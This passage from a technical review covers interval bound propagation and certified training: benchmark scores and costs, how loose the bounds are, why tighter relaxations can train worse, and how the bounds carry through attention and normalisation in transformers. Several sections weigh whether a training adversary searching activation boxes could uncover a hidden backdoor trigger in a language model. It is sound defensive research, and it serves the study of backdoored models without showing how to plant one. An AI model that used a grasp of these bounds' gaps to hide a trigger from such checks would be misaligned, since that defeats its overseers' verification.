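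Networks trained purely with intervals are even easier to verify. For Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, interval bounds gave an upper limit of 68.4% on the worst-case error, and a slow verifier that used an exact solver lowered this only to 68.0%. At ε = 2/255, the slow verifier lowered the limit more, from 55.9% to 50.0%.

A developer who wants only better behavior could skip this step. The network might well be safer than one trained on inputs alone, but the developer would have no proof of that.

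### Scores and costs in 2026

The table combines results from Mao and colleagues' benchmark with those Melis and colleagues report for AD-CERT and CC-DIST, another 2026 method that learns from an adversarially trained teacher. Each pair of numbers gives ordinary and then certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The last column gives the compute per training step as a multiple of an ordinary step's, where M is the number of PGD steps.

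| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Cost of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.7 / about 0 | 78.7 / about 0 | M + 1 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 2 |
| TAPS | 74.4 / 61.3 | 50.0 / 35.3 | Depends on the cut and the number of classes |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | M + 2 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | M + 2 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | M + 2, plus part of a pass through the teacher |
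| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | M + 2, plus a pass through the teacher |

The same network design reaches 91.3% with ordinary training, about ten points more than the most accurate certifiable network at the smaller radius. At the larger radius, the best certified accuracy among these methods is only half a point above plain IBP's. SortNet, an architecture whose output cannot change faster than its input, does better at that radius, with 40.4% certified accuracy, but worse at the smaller one. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT reaches 40.1% ordinary and 28.2% certified accuracy, compared with 26.8% and 19.8% for IBP.

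Small differences between methods mean little, because tuning and training setup can change results by more. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is on average 0.37 points higher than that of the best earlier method across the two CIFAR-10 tests and TinyImageNet, excluding SortNet, which is not a ReLU network. Kaulen and colleagues raised both the ordinary and certified accuracy of MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet by about two points through tuning alone. They also raised the ordinary accuracy of CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with a single back-substitution from the output, by almost six points on CIFAR-10. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST in their own setup, its certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 was 59.8% instead of the published 64.6%, though they note that more tuning might narrow the gap.

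Published scores are also probably too high, because researchers commonly tune settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, and every method did worse. They conclude that since IBP appeared, certified training has made clear progress at smaller radii but very little at larger ones.

TAPS requires the most computation of the methods in the table because it attacks every class separately. With eight PGD steps, ten classes and a network split into two parts that each take half the computation, one TAPS training step takes as much computation as 46 ordinary training steps. An MTL-IBP training step with eight PGD steps takes as much as ten ordinary ones.

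Certification can take longer than training. On part of an A100 graphics processor, AD-CERT took about seven hours to train on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 73 hours to certify. On TinyImageNet, it took 25 hours to train and 43 hours to certify. These networks have seven layers, and the certificates cover only small regions around the test images.

The verifier spends much of its time on images it never settles. Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 without changing how the methods compared. For the MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend that researchers design training methods that produce networks a fast verifier can certify, instead of giving slow verifiers more time to certify a few more images.

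## How loose the bounds are and what this does to training

Interval bounds are very loose on a network that was not trained to have tight ones. For one image classifier trained with PGD, IBP computes an output box about a thousand times as wide as necessary. Training against such boxes is still possible because it changes the weights, and the bounds on the finished network can be almost exact. Whether intervals are useful for training depends on how much accuracy the network loses in the process, and image classifiers have often lost a lot.

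### Propagation tightness

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao and colleagues measure looseness by propagation tightness, which is the width of the smallest box that contains all the network's real outputs divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and 0.01 means its box is 100 times as wide as the smallest box.

The formula is simplest for a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another with no ReLUs in between. The whole network then amounts to the single matrix W_L⋯W₁. If every input can move by ε, the two radii are

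$$r_{\text{exact}}=|W_L\cdots W_1|\,\varepsilon,\qquad r_{\text{IBP}}=|W_L|\cdots|W_1|\,\varepsilon$$

and the tightness T of each output is the first divided by the second. The formulas differ only in when the minus signs disappear. An input can affect an output along several paths, some positive and some negative, and in the exact formula these contributions cancel before the absolute value is taken. IBP removes the signs at every layer, so nothing can cancel.

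The two-neuron network used earlier to compare relaxations shows the effect if we leave out its ReLUs. It computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and then y = h₁ + h₂, so

$$|W_2W_1|=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad |W_2||W_1|=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

With both inputs between −1 and 1, y lies between −2 and 2, but IBP gives −4 to 4, a tightness of 0.5. The input x₂ adds to y through h₁ and subtracts the same amount through h₂, but IBP counts both as increases.

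Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes both radii equally, so a network cannot become tighter just by having smaller weights.

With ReLUs, the exact radius is hard to compute for a whole region. Mao and colleagues therefore measure tightness at a single input, for a box so small that no ReLU switches on or off inside it. Removing the neurons that are off leaves a linear network on that box. They checked this shortcut against an exact solver on a small MNIST network, and the error was at most 0.5% for perturbations up to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1.

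In the earlier ReLU example, the true worst value is −0.3, but IBP gives 0.6. The smallest correct output box would be enough to certify the network.

A box can contain unreachable states even when its tightness is 1. For the neurons max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), for example, IBP finds the smallest possible box, but that box contains the unreachable state (1, 1). An adversary that searches a box can therefore raise false alarms even when the box is as tight as possible.

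### Width and depth

Before training, tightness depends mainly on the size of the network. For a linear network with two layers, d hidden neurons and random Gaussian weights, Mao and colleagues derive the ratio of the expected radii:

$$T(d)=\frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)}{d\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac d2\right)}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}}$$

Each input reaches each output along d paths with random signs. Most of their contributions cancel, so the exact radius grows only with the square root of d. IBP adds absolute values, so its radius grows with d. With d = 500 hidden neurons, the tightness is about 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. In wide two-layer networks, ReLUs improve the tightness by a factor of about √2.

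Depth loosens the bounds even more. In a linear network with L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has d neurons, the tightness is at most T(d)^⌊L/2⌋. For seven layers of 500 neurons, that is 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so the box is more than 5,000 times too wide. Changing the scale of the initial weights does not affect tightness.

### How training tightens the bounds

Mao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, interval training raises tightness in deep linear networks. They show that a small gradient step never lowers tightness if it lowers the extra loss that comes from using a box instead of a single input. The proof assumes that changing the weights affects the exact radius much less than the IBP radius. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which is nearly the same as assuming that training can shrink the false part of the box without shrinking the real part.

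Experiments on ReLU networks agree with the theorem. Mao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. Interval training raised the tightness to 0.98 as the radius grew, while PGD training barely changed it.

The looseness can disappear completely on the training data. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) studies a two-layer ReLU classifier in which only the first layer is trained. If the network is wide enough and the radius is small enough, interval training almost certainly reaches a state where IBP certifies every training example, so its results on those examples match the network's true robustness. However, the radius the proof allows falls with the cube of the number of training examples, other things being equal. For larger radii the proof gives no guarantee,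 however wide the network is.

Bounds are easier to tighten in wide networks because fewer quantities have to share the same neurons. Suppose the data vary in only k directions, and a linear layer compresses each input to k numbers before the next layer restores it. Every data point comes back unchanged, but a box around it grows. For k = 100 and a much larger input dimension, Mao and colleagues' formulas imply that a box of radius 1 comes back with a radius of about 64 under IBP. Even the smallest box containing every possible output has a radius of about 8. A layer as wide as the input avoids this growth because it can copy each number separately.

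Width and depth also have different effects on trained networks. Mao and colleagues trained networks of three to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. When they widened a seven-layer network to as much as 16 times its usual width, this share kept rising, though by less each time. Wider networks had higher certified accuracy on test images in all but one of their comparisons, usually by less than a percentage point.

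### Why tight bounds cost accuracy

IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if no two paths from the same input to the same output have opposite signs. Under this condition, if all the weights are nonzero and the two layers multiply to a d × d matrix, a designer can choose only 2d − 1 of the matrix's d² signs freely. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, that is 199 of 10,000 signs.

In such a network, any two outputs must respond to every input in the same direction, or to every input in opposite directions. If brightening one pixel raises the scores for both "cat" and "dog", then no other pixel can raise one score and lower the other. A classifier needs such pixels to tell cats from dogs. Setting some weights to zero relaxes the restriction but also removes connections the network could have used.

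A small change to the two-neuron network shows how training against a bound can weaken a useful signal. Let the first layer compute h₁ = x₁ + s·x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − s·x₂, where s starts at 1. Let y = h₁ + h₂ be a danger score, and let y′ = h₁ − h₂ be an output that the user needs. Then

$$y=2x_1,\qquad y'=2s\,x_2,\qquad y_{\text{IBP}}\le 2+2s$$

Training can lower the bound on y by shrinking s. At s = 0.25, the bound falls from 4 to 2.5 and the tightness of y rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but y′ drops to a quarter of its original strength. The network is no safer, because the danger score never depended on x₂ and its real maximum is still 2. A network that stored x₁ in one neuron and x₂ in the other would have exact bounds on both outputs and keep y′ at full strength, but following the gradient of the bound on y does not produce that network.

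ReLU networks can also remove conflicting paths by switching neurons off. The CTBENCH benchmark gives mixed evidence on whether this explains much of the lost accuracy, as researchers once thought. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that TAPS and MTL-IBP, which mix intervals with an adversarial search, switch off more neurons than plain IBP but are still more accurate. At ε = 0.3, both methods keep more neurons active than they do at 0.1, whereas IBP does not. Accuracy therefore seems to depend less on how many neurons are active than on whether the network can keep the ones it needs.

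### Measured tightness

The table gives results for a four-layer convolutional network that Mao and colleagues used to compare five training methods on CIFAR-10. IBP-R adds a weak interval penalty to adversarial training, and COLT searches zonotopes without using interval bounds. The accuracy figures for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

| Training method | ε = 2/255: tightness | Ordinary / certified accuracy (%) | ε = 8/255: tightness | Ordinary / certified accuracy (%) |
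|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 / not reported | 0.007 | 69.3 / not reported |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 / 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 / 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 / 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 / 31.0 |

At the larger radius, interval training removes nearly all the looseness, but the resulting network is 27 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the PGD network. For a developer deciding whether to train against intervals, this accuracy loss matters more than the PGD network's tightness of 0.007.

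At the smaller radius, a network's interval bounds can be too tight for the best accuracy. IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy in the table even though its interval boxes are about 30 times too wide. Mao and colleagues found that shrinking the box that SABR propagates improved both ordinary and certified accuracy, until the box's radius reached 40% of ε and the tightness fell below 0.5. Tightness depended mostly on the size of the propagated box and much less on ε.

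In the later benchmark, Mao and colleagues found the same pattern for other methods. At small radii, the methods with the highest certified accuracy always had the lowest tightness, and the best had a tightness close to zero. At large radii, the networks were much tighter, but networks of similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

These small-radius successes are less encouraging for an adversary that sets activations directly. Researchers certify networks like the IBP-R one with slower, more precise verifiers, and a loose interval box does no harm if the verifier doesn't rely on it. But an adversary that searches the box can choose unreachable states. With a tightness of 0.033, about 97% of the box's width in each output direction is unreachable.

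### Why tighter relaxations can train worse

Training against a tighter relaxation often makes the result worse. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared five relaxations by training the same small MNIST network with each at ε = 0.3. It ranked their tightness by how many images each could certify on an ordinarily trained network over a range of radii. Intervals were the loosest by far, but training with them gave 86.8% certified accuracy, compared with 70.2% for CROWN, the tightest, and 69.8% for a zonotope method. Across six combinations of dataset and network, intervals did best in five and came a close second in the other.

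Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, the best network for the tighter one has at least as high a certified accuracy, so a perfect optimiser would not have this problem. The problem must come from how gradient descent searches for that network, and they identify two properties that make the search harder.

One is that the bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and one adjustable offset w:

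$$y=\max(x+w,\,0)+1$$

The true minimum of y is 1 for every w up to 1, and interval bounds give exactly this value. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a single straight line, using either z ≥ 0 or z ≥ h, whichever leaves less area. For w between −1 and 0 it uses the first, which gives a lower bound of 1 on y. Just above 0 it switches to the second, and the bound drops to about 0. The gradient of the bound is zero below the jump, so it does not resist any other part of the loss that pushes w upward, towards the much worse bound.

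The other property, sensitivity, measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Along a straight line in the space of first-layer weights, each interval bound is piecewise linear. In CROWN and zonotope methods, the slope u/(u − l) used for each unstable ReLU also depends on the weights. Every further layer combines many such fractions, so the final bound is a ratio of two polynomials. For two ReLU layers of 100 neurons each, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree. Real networks need not come close to this limit, but such functions can have many poor local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

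The researchers tested the effect of jumps by deliberately loosening intervals. In one version, they widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. In another, the added width jumped as the bounds moved but never exceeded that fixed amount. With a few jumps, the second version reached 81.8% certified accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the first. With very frequent jumps it fell to 57.0%, even though its bounds were tighter than the first version's. The researchers also tried to repair existing relaxations, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat plain intervals.

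### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and poor local optima are the cause, smoothing them out should make tight relaxations more useful. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over nearby settings, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. In the one-neuron example, the smoothed loss starts to fall before w reaches the jump, so its gradient indicates the drop ahead. Too little smoothing leaves the bad optima in place, while too much flattens the loss or moves the good optima.

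The first method estimates the smoothed gradient by trying 128 random changes to the weights, each in both directions, and comparing the losses. The table gives certified accuracy for a small three-layer convolutional network. DeepPoly is the same relaxation as CROWN.

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, ordinary gradient | 91.2% | 77.2% | 37.7% | 25.7% |
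| DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | 90.0% | 66.7% | 36.7% | 23.0% |
| Intervals, smoothed | 87.0% | 74.0% | 34.1% | 21.8% |
| DeepPoly, smoothed | 91.5% | 74.3% | 39.0% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, the tighter relaxation gives the best results in all four columns, as expected from the explanation. But smoothing makes interval training worse, probably because 128 random directions give only a rough estimate of the gradient. Interval training with an ordinary gradient is still the best choice at the two larger radii.

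Balauca and colleagues' second method averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted settings of the weights, which only doubles the computation. With this smoothing, DeepPoly reached 54.9% certified accuracy on a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, against 53.8% for MTL-IBP and 45.4% for intervals. DeepPoly had already reached 53.2% without smoothing, so most of its lead over intervals did not come from smoothing. DeepPoly bounds took too much computation for the seven-layer network that most researchers use, on which MTL-IBP reaches 64.4%.

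Other results also suggest that the paradox depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues measured 57.1% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP and 56.0% for plain intervals at ε = 2/255. At 8/255, plain intervals did better, with 35.3% compared with 32.6% for CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP can shift gradually from the tighter bounds to plain intervals during training, and Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to choose how far to shift. The best settings kept much of the tighter bound at 2/255 and almost none of it at 8/255. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii require much more restricted weights, and that interval training restricts the weights more strongly.

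Although interval bounds are loose, they remain the standard choice for training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) says they are preferred because they are easy to optimise, while verifiers of finished networks use tighter bounds.

### Losing real robustness as well

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found that networks trained with relaxations were in most cases easier to attack than adversarially trained networks. Those networks therefore lacked the added robustness that might have justified their lower accuracy on ordinary images. The study compared PGD-style adversarial training with interval training, CROWN-IBP and Kolter and Wong's method, and tested every network with AutoAttack, a strong collection of attacks.

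On CIFAR-10, the best certified method had an error rate up to 25 percentage points higher than adversarial training on ordinary images, and up to 15 points higher under attack. On TinyImageNet, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. The exception was MNIST with a separate limit on the change to each pixel, where the best certified method had a lower error rate under attack.

The gaps were larger when the attacker could move the whole image by a limited Euclidean distance. Here Kolter and Wong's method was the best certified method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and intervals were the worst, the opposite of the usual paradox. Adversaries that perturb activations also tend to use Euclidean balls, so the success of intervals against changes to individual pixels may not carry over to them.

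De Bartolomeis and colleagues link the gap to unstable neurons, the only neurons where the relaxation adds unreachable states. They varied three conditions that affect the number of unstable neurons, and found that the gap widened when the perturbations were larger, when the classes were closer together, and when more of the allowed perturbations pointed toward the boundary between classes. On artificial data made of two concentric spheres, allowing more perturbations toward the boundary opened a gap of up to 25 percentage points on unaltered inputs and 45 under attack, even though the perturbations were no larger. This is a problem for a training adversary because its set is supposed to include the directions that lead to failure.

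The study predates or leaves out the methods that mix intervals with adversarial search, which have narrowed the gap. In the CTBENCH results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the MTL-IBP network's accuracy under attack was within five points of the PGD network's, while the IBP network was 16 points behind. At 8/255, SABR matched PGD at about 36%, but Mao and colleagues also tested EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, which reached 42.5%. A developer who wants resistance to attack but doesn't need a proof would still do better to train without the bounds.

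Some evidence suggests that certified training has benefits outside the certified region. On MNIST images with corruptions such as blur or added stripes, networks with certified training often kept more of their accuracy than ordinarily trained networks. Certified training helped greatly with some corruptions but seriously hurt accuracy on others, mostly those on which adversarial training also failed.

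### Comparing whole trade-offs

Almost every certified training method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network from each method can be misleading. Kaulen and colleagues' 2026 re-evaluation compares the full range of trade-offs instead. For each method and test, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings and kept those that no other combination beat on both measures. The resulting curve, called a Pareto front, shows how much ordinary accuracy a developer must give up for each gain in certified accuracy.

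This changes the ranking of the methods. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, SABR and MTL-IBP provide all the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. SABR is generally better for keeping ordinary accuracy high, and MTL-IBP for certifying the most inputs. At 8/255, all four methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared provide some of the best trade-offs, and the two oldest, IBP and CROWN-IBP, do best at the higher levels of ordinary accuracy. Earlier comparisons found large differences in ordinary accuracy at this radius between methods with nearly the same certified accuracy, but those differences are much smaller with better tuning.

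The best settings often used a larger radius for training than for testing. Poor settings therefore caused some of the accuracy loss in older methods, but even well-tuned networks remain far less accurate than ordinary ones.

Part of the remaining drop in accuracy may come from using the same radius for every image. Some images lie close to the boundary between classes, and requiring a large certified region around them distorts the network's answers elsewhere. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) gives each image its own radius. During training, the method finds the largest radius at which intervals can still certify the image, up to a fixed maximum, and computes the worst-case loss at that radius. Lowering this loss increases the radius. Misclassified images get a radius of zero.

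On CIFAR-10, at 75% ordinary accuracy, the average certified radius was 18% of the maximum, compared with 9% for interval training with one shared radius. On TinyImageNet, at 38% ordinary accuracy, the figures were 14% and 7%. Nurlanov and colleagues verified all of these networks with intervals alone, so the gap might be different with a slower verifier.

Adaptive radii make sense for small regions around known images, where a certificate for a smaller region is still useful. They help less against a hidden trigger, because the set must then contain every possible input. Shrinking it around difficult cases would leave some inputs out, and the trigger could be among them.

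## Applying the bounds to transformers and large language models

Computing interval bounds for a large language model takes only a few times as much computation as running it, but the bounds would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything useful. Large language models are transformers, which multiply and divide activations by other activations, whereas the image classifiers in earlier sections mostly multiply them by fixed weights. Researchers have proved properties of whole transformers with up to about a dozen blocks of layers. For larger models, including some with billions of parameters, they have bounded only the last layer or a small module attached to the model.

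### What attention does to bounds

A transformer holds one activation vector for each token and updates these vectors in a series of blocks. In each block, attention moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector q for the token it is updating, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ for every token j that it may read. It combines them like this:

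$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt m},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here m is the number of entries in q. The scores s determine how much weight each token gets. The middle formula, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values.

The query and the keys both depend on the input, so every term of an attention score is a product of two uncertain numbers. Suppose one term multiplies a query entry of 1 + x by a key entry of 1 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Each entry lies between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts the product between 0 and 4. The real product is 1 − x², which never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic allows 4 because it lets both entries equal 2 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

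A linear relaxation bounds the product by a plane instead. Let q and k now stand for the two single entries, with q between q_L and q_U and k between k_L and k_U. Neither q − q_L nor k_U − k can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out gives the bound on the left below, and the same argument with q_U − q and k − k_L gives the one on the right:

$$qk\le k_U\,q+q_L\,k-q_L k_U,\qquad qk\le k_L\,q+q_U\,k-q_U k_L$$

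In the example, these bounds are 2q and 2k, and each alone still allows the product to be as large as 4. Their average is q + k, in which x cancels, so the product is at most 2.

A transformer verifier by Shi and colleagues (2020) always uses the left-hand plane. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses both. The smaller of two numbers A and B equals A − max(A − B, 0), so the method can treat the choice between the planes as a ReLU and apply existing ReLU relaxations. One version of the method picks a plane by a fixed rule, and the other uses gradient steps to search for the best bound.

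The effect of these choices depends on how far the input can move. The table gives upper bounds on the same product when x lies between −ρ and ρ.

| Bound | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.21 | 4 |
| One plane | 1.03 | 4 |
| Average of the two planes | 1.01 | 2 |
| True maximum | 1 | 1 |

For small ρ, the interval bound's error shrinks in proportion to ρ, while the planes' errors shrink in proportion to ρ². Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, finds that intervals have the same weakness for a whole attention head. However small the perturbation, they overestimate its effect by a fixed fraction of how far the output can actually move.

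A score adds up many such products. GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, uses 64 products per score and divides their sum by 8. If all 64 had the form above, each with its own x between −1 and 1, the score could not exceed 8, but interval bounds would allow values up to 32.

Softmax then turns loose bounds on the scores into nearly useless bounds on the attention weights. With two tokens scored s₁ and s₂, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(s₂−s₁)). If the scores start out equal and each can move up or down by 0.5, the weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If each can move by 3, it lies between 0.002 and 0.998, which barely limits which token the head attends to.

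The head then multiplies these weights by values that are also uncertain. Interval arithmetic loses precision here even when the values are known. If both tokens have the value 10, the output is exactly 10, because the weights add up to 1. But interval arithmetic lets each weight vary independently between 0.27 and 0.73, so it gives a range of 5.4 to 14.6. A verifier can correct this particular error by limiting the output to the range of the values being averaged.

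Ataei argues that the product of query and key, rather than softmax, makes a head's exact worst case hard to compute. If the query is fixed and the other tokens vary within boxes or ellipsoids, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time. If the query also varies, the problem over boxes is NP-hard even with only two tokens. An exact solution is practical for any query when each token can only be replaced by one from a given list.

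Ataei's relaxation represents the scores, weights and values jointly, using a semidefinite matrix and a set that describes the exponential function. On GPT-2 small, its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN for all 144 heads, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Standard methods do worse partly because they relax one operation at a time and add up worst cases that can't all occur together. But each certificate covers only one head, and a verifier for the whole model would have to carry the bounds through 12 blocks.

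### Normalisation and depth

The RMS normalisation before each attention layer and feed-forward network divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries, so the divisor is uncertain too. Suppose an activation has two entries, both equal to a, and a lies between 1 and 3. The root mean square is also a, so the normalised activation is always (1, 1). Interval arithmetic treats the entry and the divisor as independent numbers between 1 and 3, so it bounds each normalised entry only between 0.33 and 3.

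The length limit of √d derived earlier lowers the 3 in this example to 1.41, but at a width of 4096 it only limits each entry to 64.

Each block then adds its outputs to a running total, x. Suppose a layer outputs −x/2. The new total is x/2, so the true range halves. Interval arithmetic treats x and −x/2 as unrelated and adds their radii, so the computed range grows by half. GPT-2 small makes 24 such additions. If each one widened the computed range by half, the final range would be about 17,000 times as wide as the first.

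Normalisation stops the bounds from growing without limit, but they can still become too loose to be useful. Once every entry of the normalised activation has reached its limit, the box contains the normalised activation of every possible prompt. The box then gives no information about the original prompt, even if the verifier started from a tiny ball around it.

The previous section's theorem about width and depth covers networks without attention, but work on fine-tuning suggests that the problem is general. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a box of weights around a trained network such that every network in the box still performs an old task well enough. Because both the weights and the activations after the first layer are uncertain, most layers multiply two uncertain quantities, as attention does.

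Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that the interval bounds loosen with depth and width, and that early layers contribute disproportionately to the looseness of the output. This happens because an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones. If every layer tripled the width of an interval, an uncertainty of 0.01 after the first of ten layers would grow to almost 200 by the last. In a deep enough network, the early weights may therefore have so little room to change that they are effectively frozen.

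In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) also found that their bounds loosened as the trained network got deeper, which they call inherent to interval propagation. Both projects include tests with language models, but those tests bound only a classifier that reads the language model's output vectors. The 2026 tests used Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, without passing intervals through any of their blocks.

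A training adversary for a large transformer would therefore have to propagate bounds through only a few layers. It could start from real inputs and stop after a block or two, or start from a ball or fitted shape at a late layer and bound only what follows. Stopping early may leave out the layers that recognise a trigger, and starting late removes the guarantee that the set contains the trigger state.

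### Language models trained against bounds

Certified training for language began with word substitutions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), each word has a list of allowed replacements, and the classifier should give the same answer whichever replacements an attacker chooses. A 20-word sentence with five options per word has about 10<sup>14</sup> versions, too many to test. Interval bound propagation encloses the vectors of the options at each position and covers all versions in one pass. The bounds were generally loose but became much tighter when the researchers trained the network to lower them, as with image classifiers.

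*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts from a tighter set, the convex hull of the options' vectors. A linear function on this hull is largest and smallest at the options themselves, so the verifier only has to compare its values there. Suppose a word has two options with vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a neuron computes x₁ − x₂. The neuron outputs 0 for both, so the hull gives 0 as both the lower and upper bound, while a box around the two vectors would allow anything from −1 to 1. During training, the weight of the ordinary loss falls steadily from 1 to 0.25, and the worst-case loss gets the remaining weight.

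Unlike a small ball around a token's vector, these sets contain texts that an attacker could type. They contain only the substitutions someone has listed, so they would include the factors of RSA-2048 only if the developer already had them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes methods based on interval propagation as not applicable to models that read characters or parts of words. Nearly all current language models read parts of words. A synonym may have more parts than the original word, which shifts every later token, so the intervals for the two versions no longer line up.

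*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extends this kind of training to a transformer that classifies the sentiment of a text. The transformer has one block, four attention heads and a hidden size of 64. Training starts with each replacement word's vector close to the original word's and gradually moves it to its real position. Training then continues for another 15 passes through the data with the vectors at their real positions.

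The last passes use only intervals, which don't account for any limit on how many words the attacker may replace. The transformer therefore had to be trained against an attacker who could replace every word at once, even if the test allowed only a few replacements.

No one seems to have published an example of certified training on a much larger language model. The largest network of any kind described here that was trained this way is Gowal and colleagues' ImageNet classifier, which has 1.8 million hidden neurons.

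### Verifying whole transformers after training

Verification without certified training has worked on somewhat deeper language models. Shi and colleagues' 2020 verifier used linear bounds and allowed an attacker to perturb at most two words. Bonaert and colleagues' 2021 verifier, DeepT, replaced the linear bounds with zonotopes and could handle longer sentences with every word perturbed. Both verifiers surround each word's vector with a ball, usually without checking whether the ball contains any other word.

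Liu and colleagues tested their improved product bounds on ten models, including small sentiment classifiers and TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. On 140 tasks per model, they searched for the largest perturbation that provably leaves the answer unchanged. Their bounds were tighter than those of Shi and colleagues on most tasks but took longer to compute.

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, made sure that the balls contain real words. They wanted to prove that a model predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year gives the same answer if someone swaps the gendered words in the description. The method works as follows:

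1. Train the word vectors first, pulling gendered pairs such as "man" and "woman" together and pushing unrelated words apart. Then freeze them.
2. Train a transformer on the salary task using these vectors.
3. For each test sentence, surround every word's vector with a box of radius ε, propagate the boxes through the whole model as zonotopes, and search for the largest ε at which the answer provably stays the same.
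4. Count the sentence as certified if this ε is at least as large as the distance from any gendered word to its listed alternatives.

They did the same for a model that detects toxic comments, where the attacker swaps offensive words for similar ones. Each test used 50 sentences.

| Task | Blocks | Test accuracy | Sentences certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 8 | 88% | 90% |
| Salary | 10 | 88% | 12% |
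| Toxic comments | 3 | 95% | 50% |

The deeper salary model has only two more blocks than the shallower one, but its share of certified sentences is 12% rather than 90%. Chen and colleagues point out that the deeper model could be harder to verify or could be unfair, and their method can't distinguish between the two. Looser bounds seem the likelier explanation, since the models are equally accurate and bounds usually loosen with depth. Running the deeper model on gender-swapped versions of its uncertified sentences would help settle this, because any changed answer would prove unfairness.

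The successful certificates also rely on an unusually small perturbation. After the word vectors are specially trained, the gendered words differ by at most 0.0003 in any coordinate. The distances Chen and colleagues list for toxic words are roughly ten times larger, which may be one reason a model with only three blocks could be certified on just half of its sentences. A developer can train word vectors to be close together only after deciding which differences the model should ignore, so this preparation doesn't help with a trigger that nobody has identified.

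Chen and colleagues did not test BERT because they considered verifying it intractable. The deepest language models with certificates appear to be small sentiment classifiers with 12 blocks, which Bonaert and colleagues had already verified with DeepT. Like the salary models, these classifiers only choose between two answers, whereas a certificate for a chat model would have to hold for each token of its reply.

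### Bounding only the last layer

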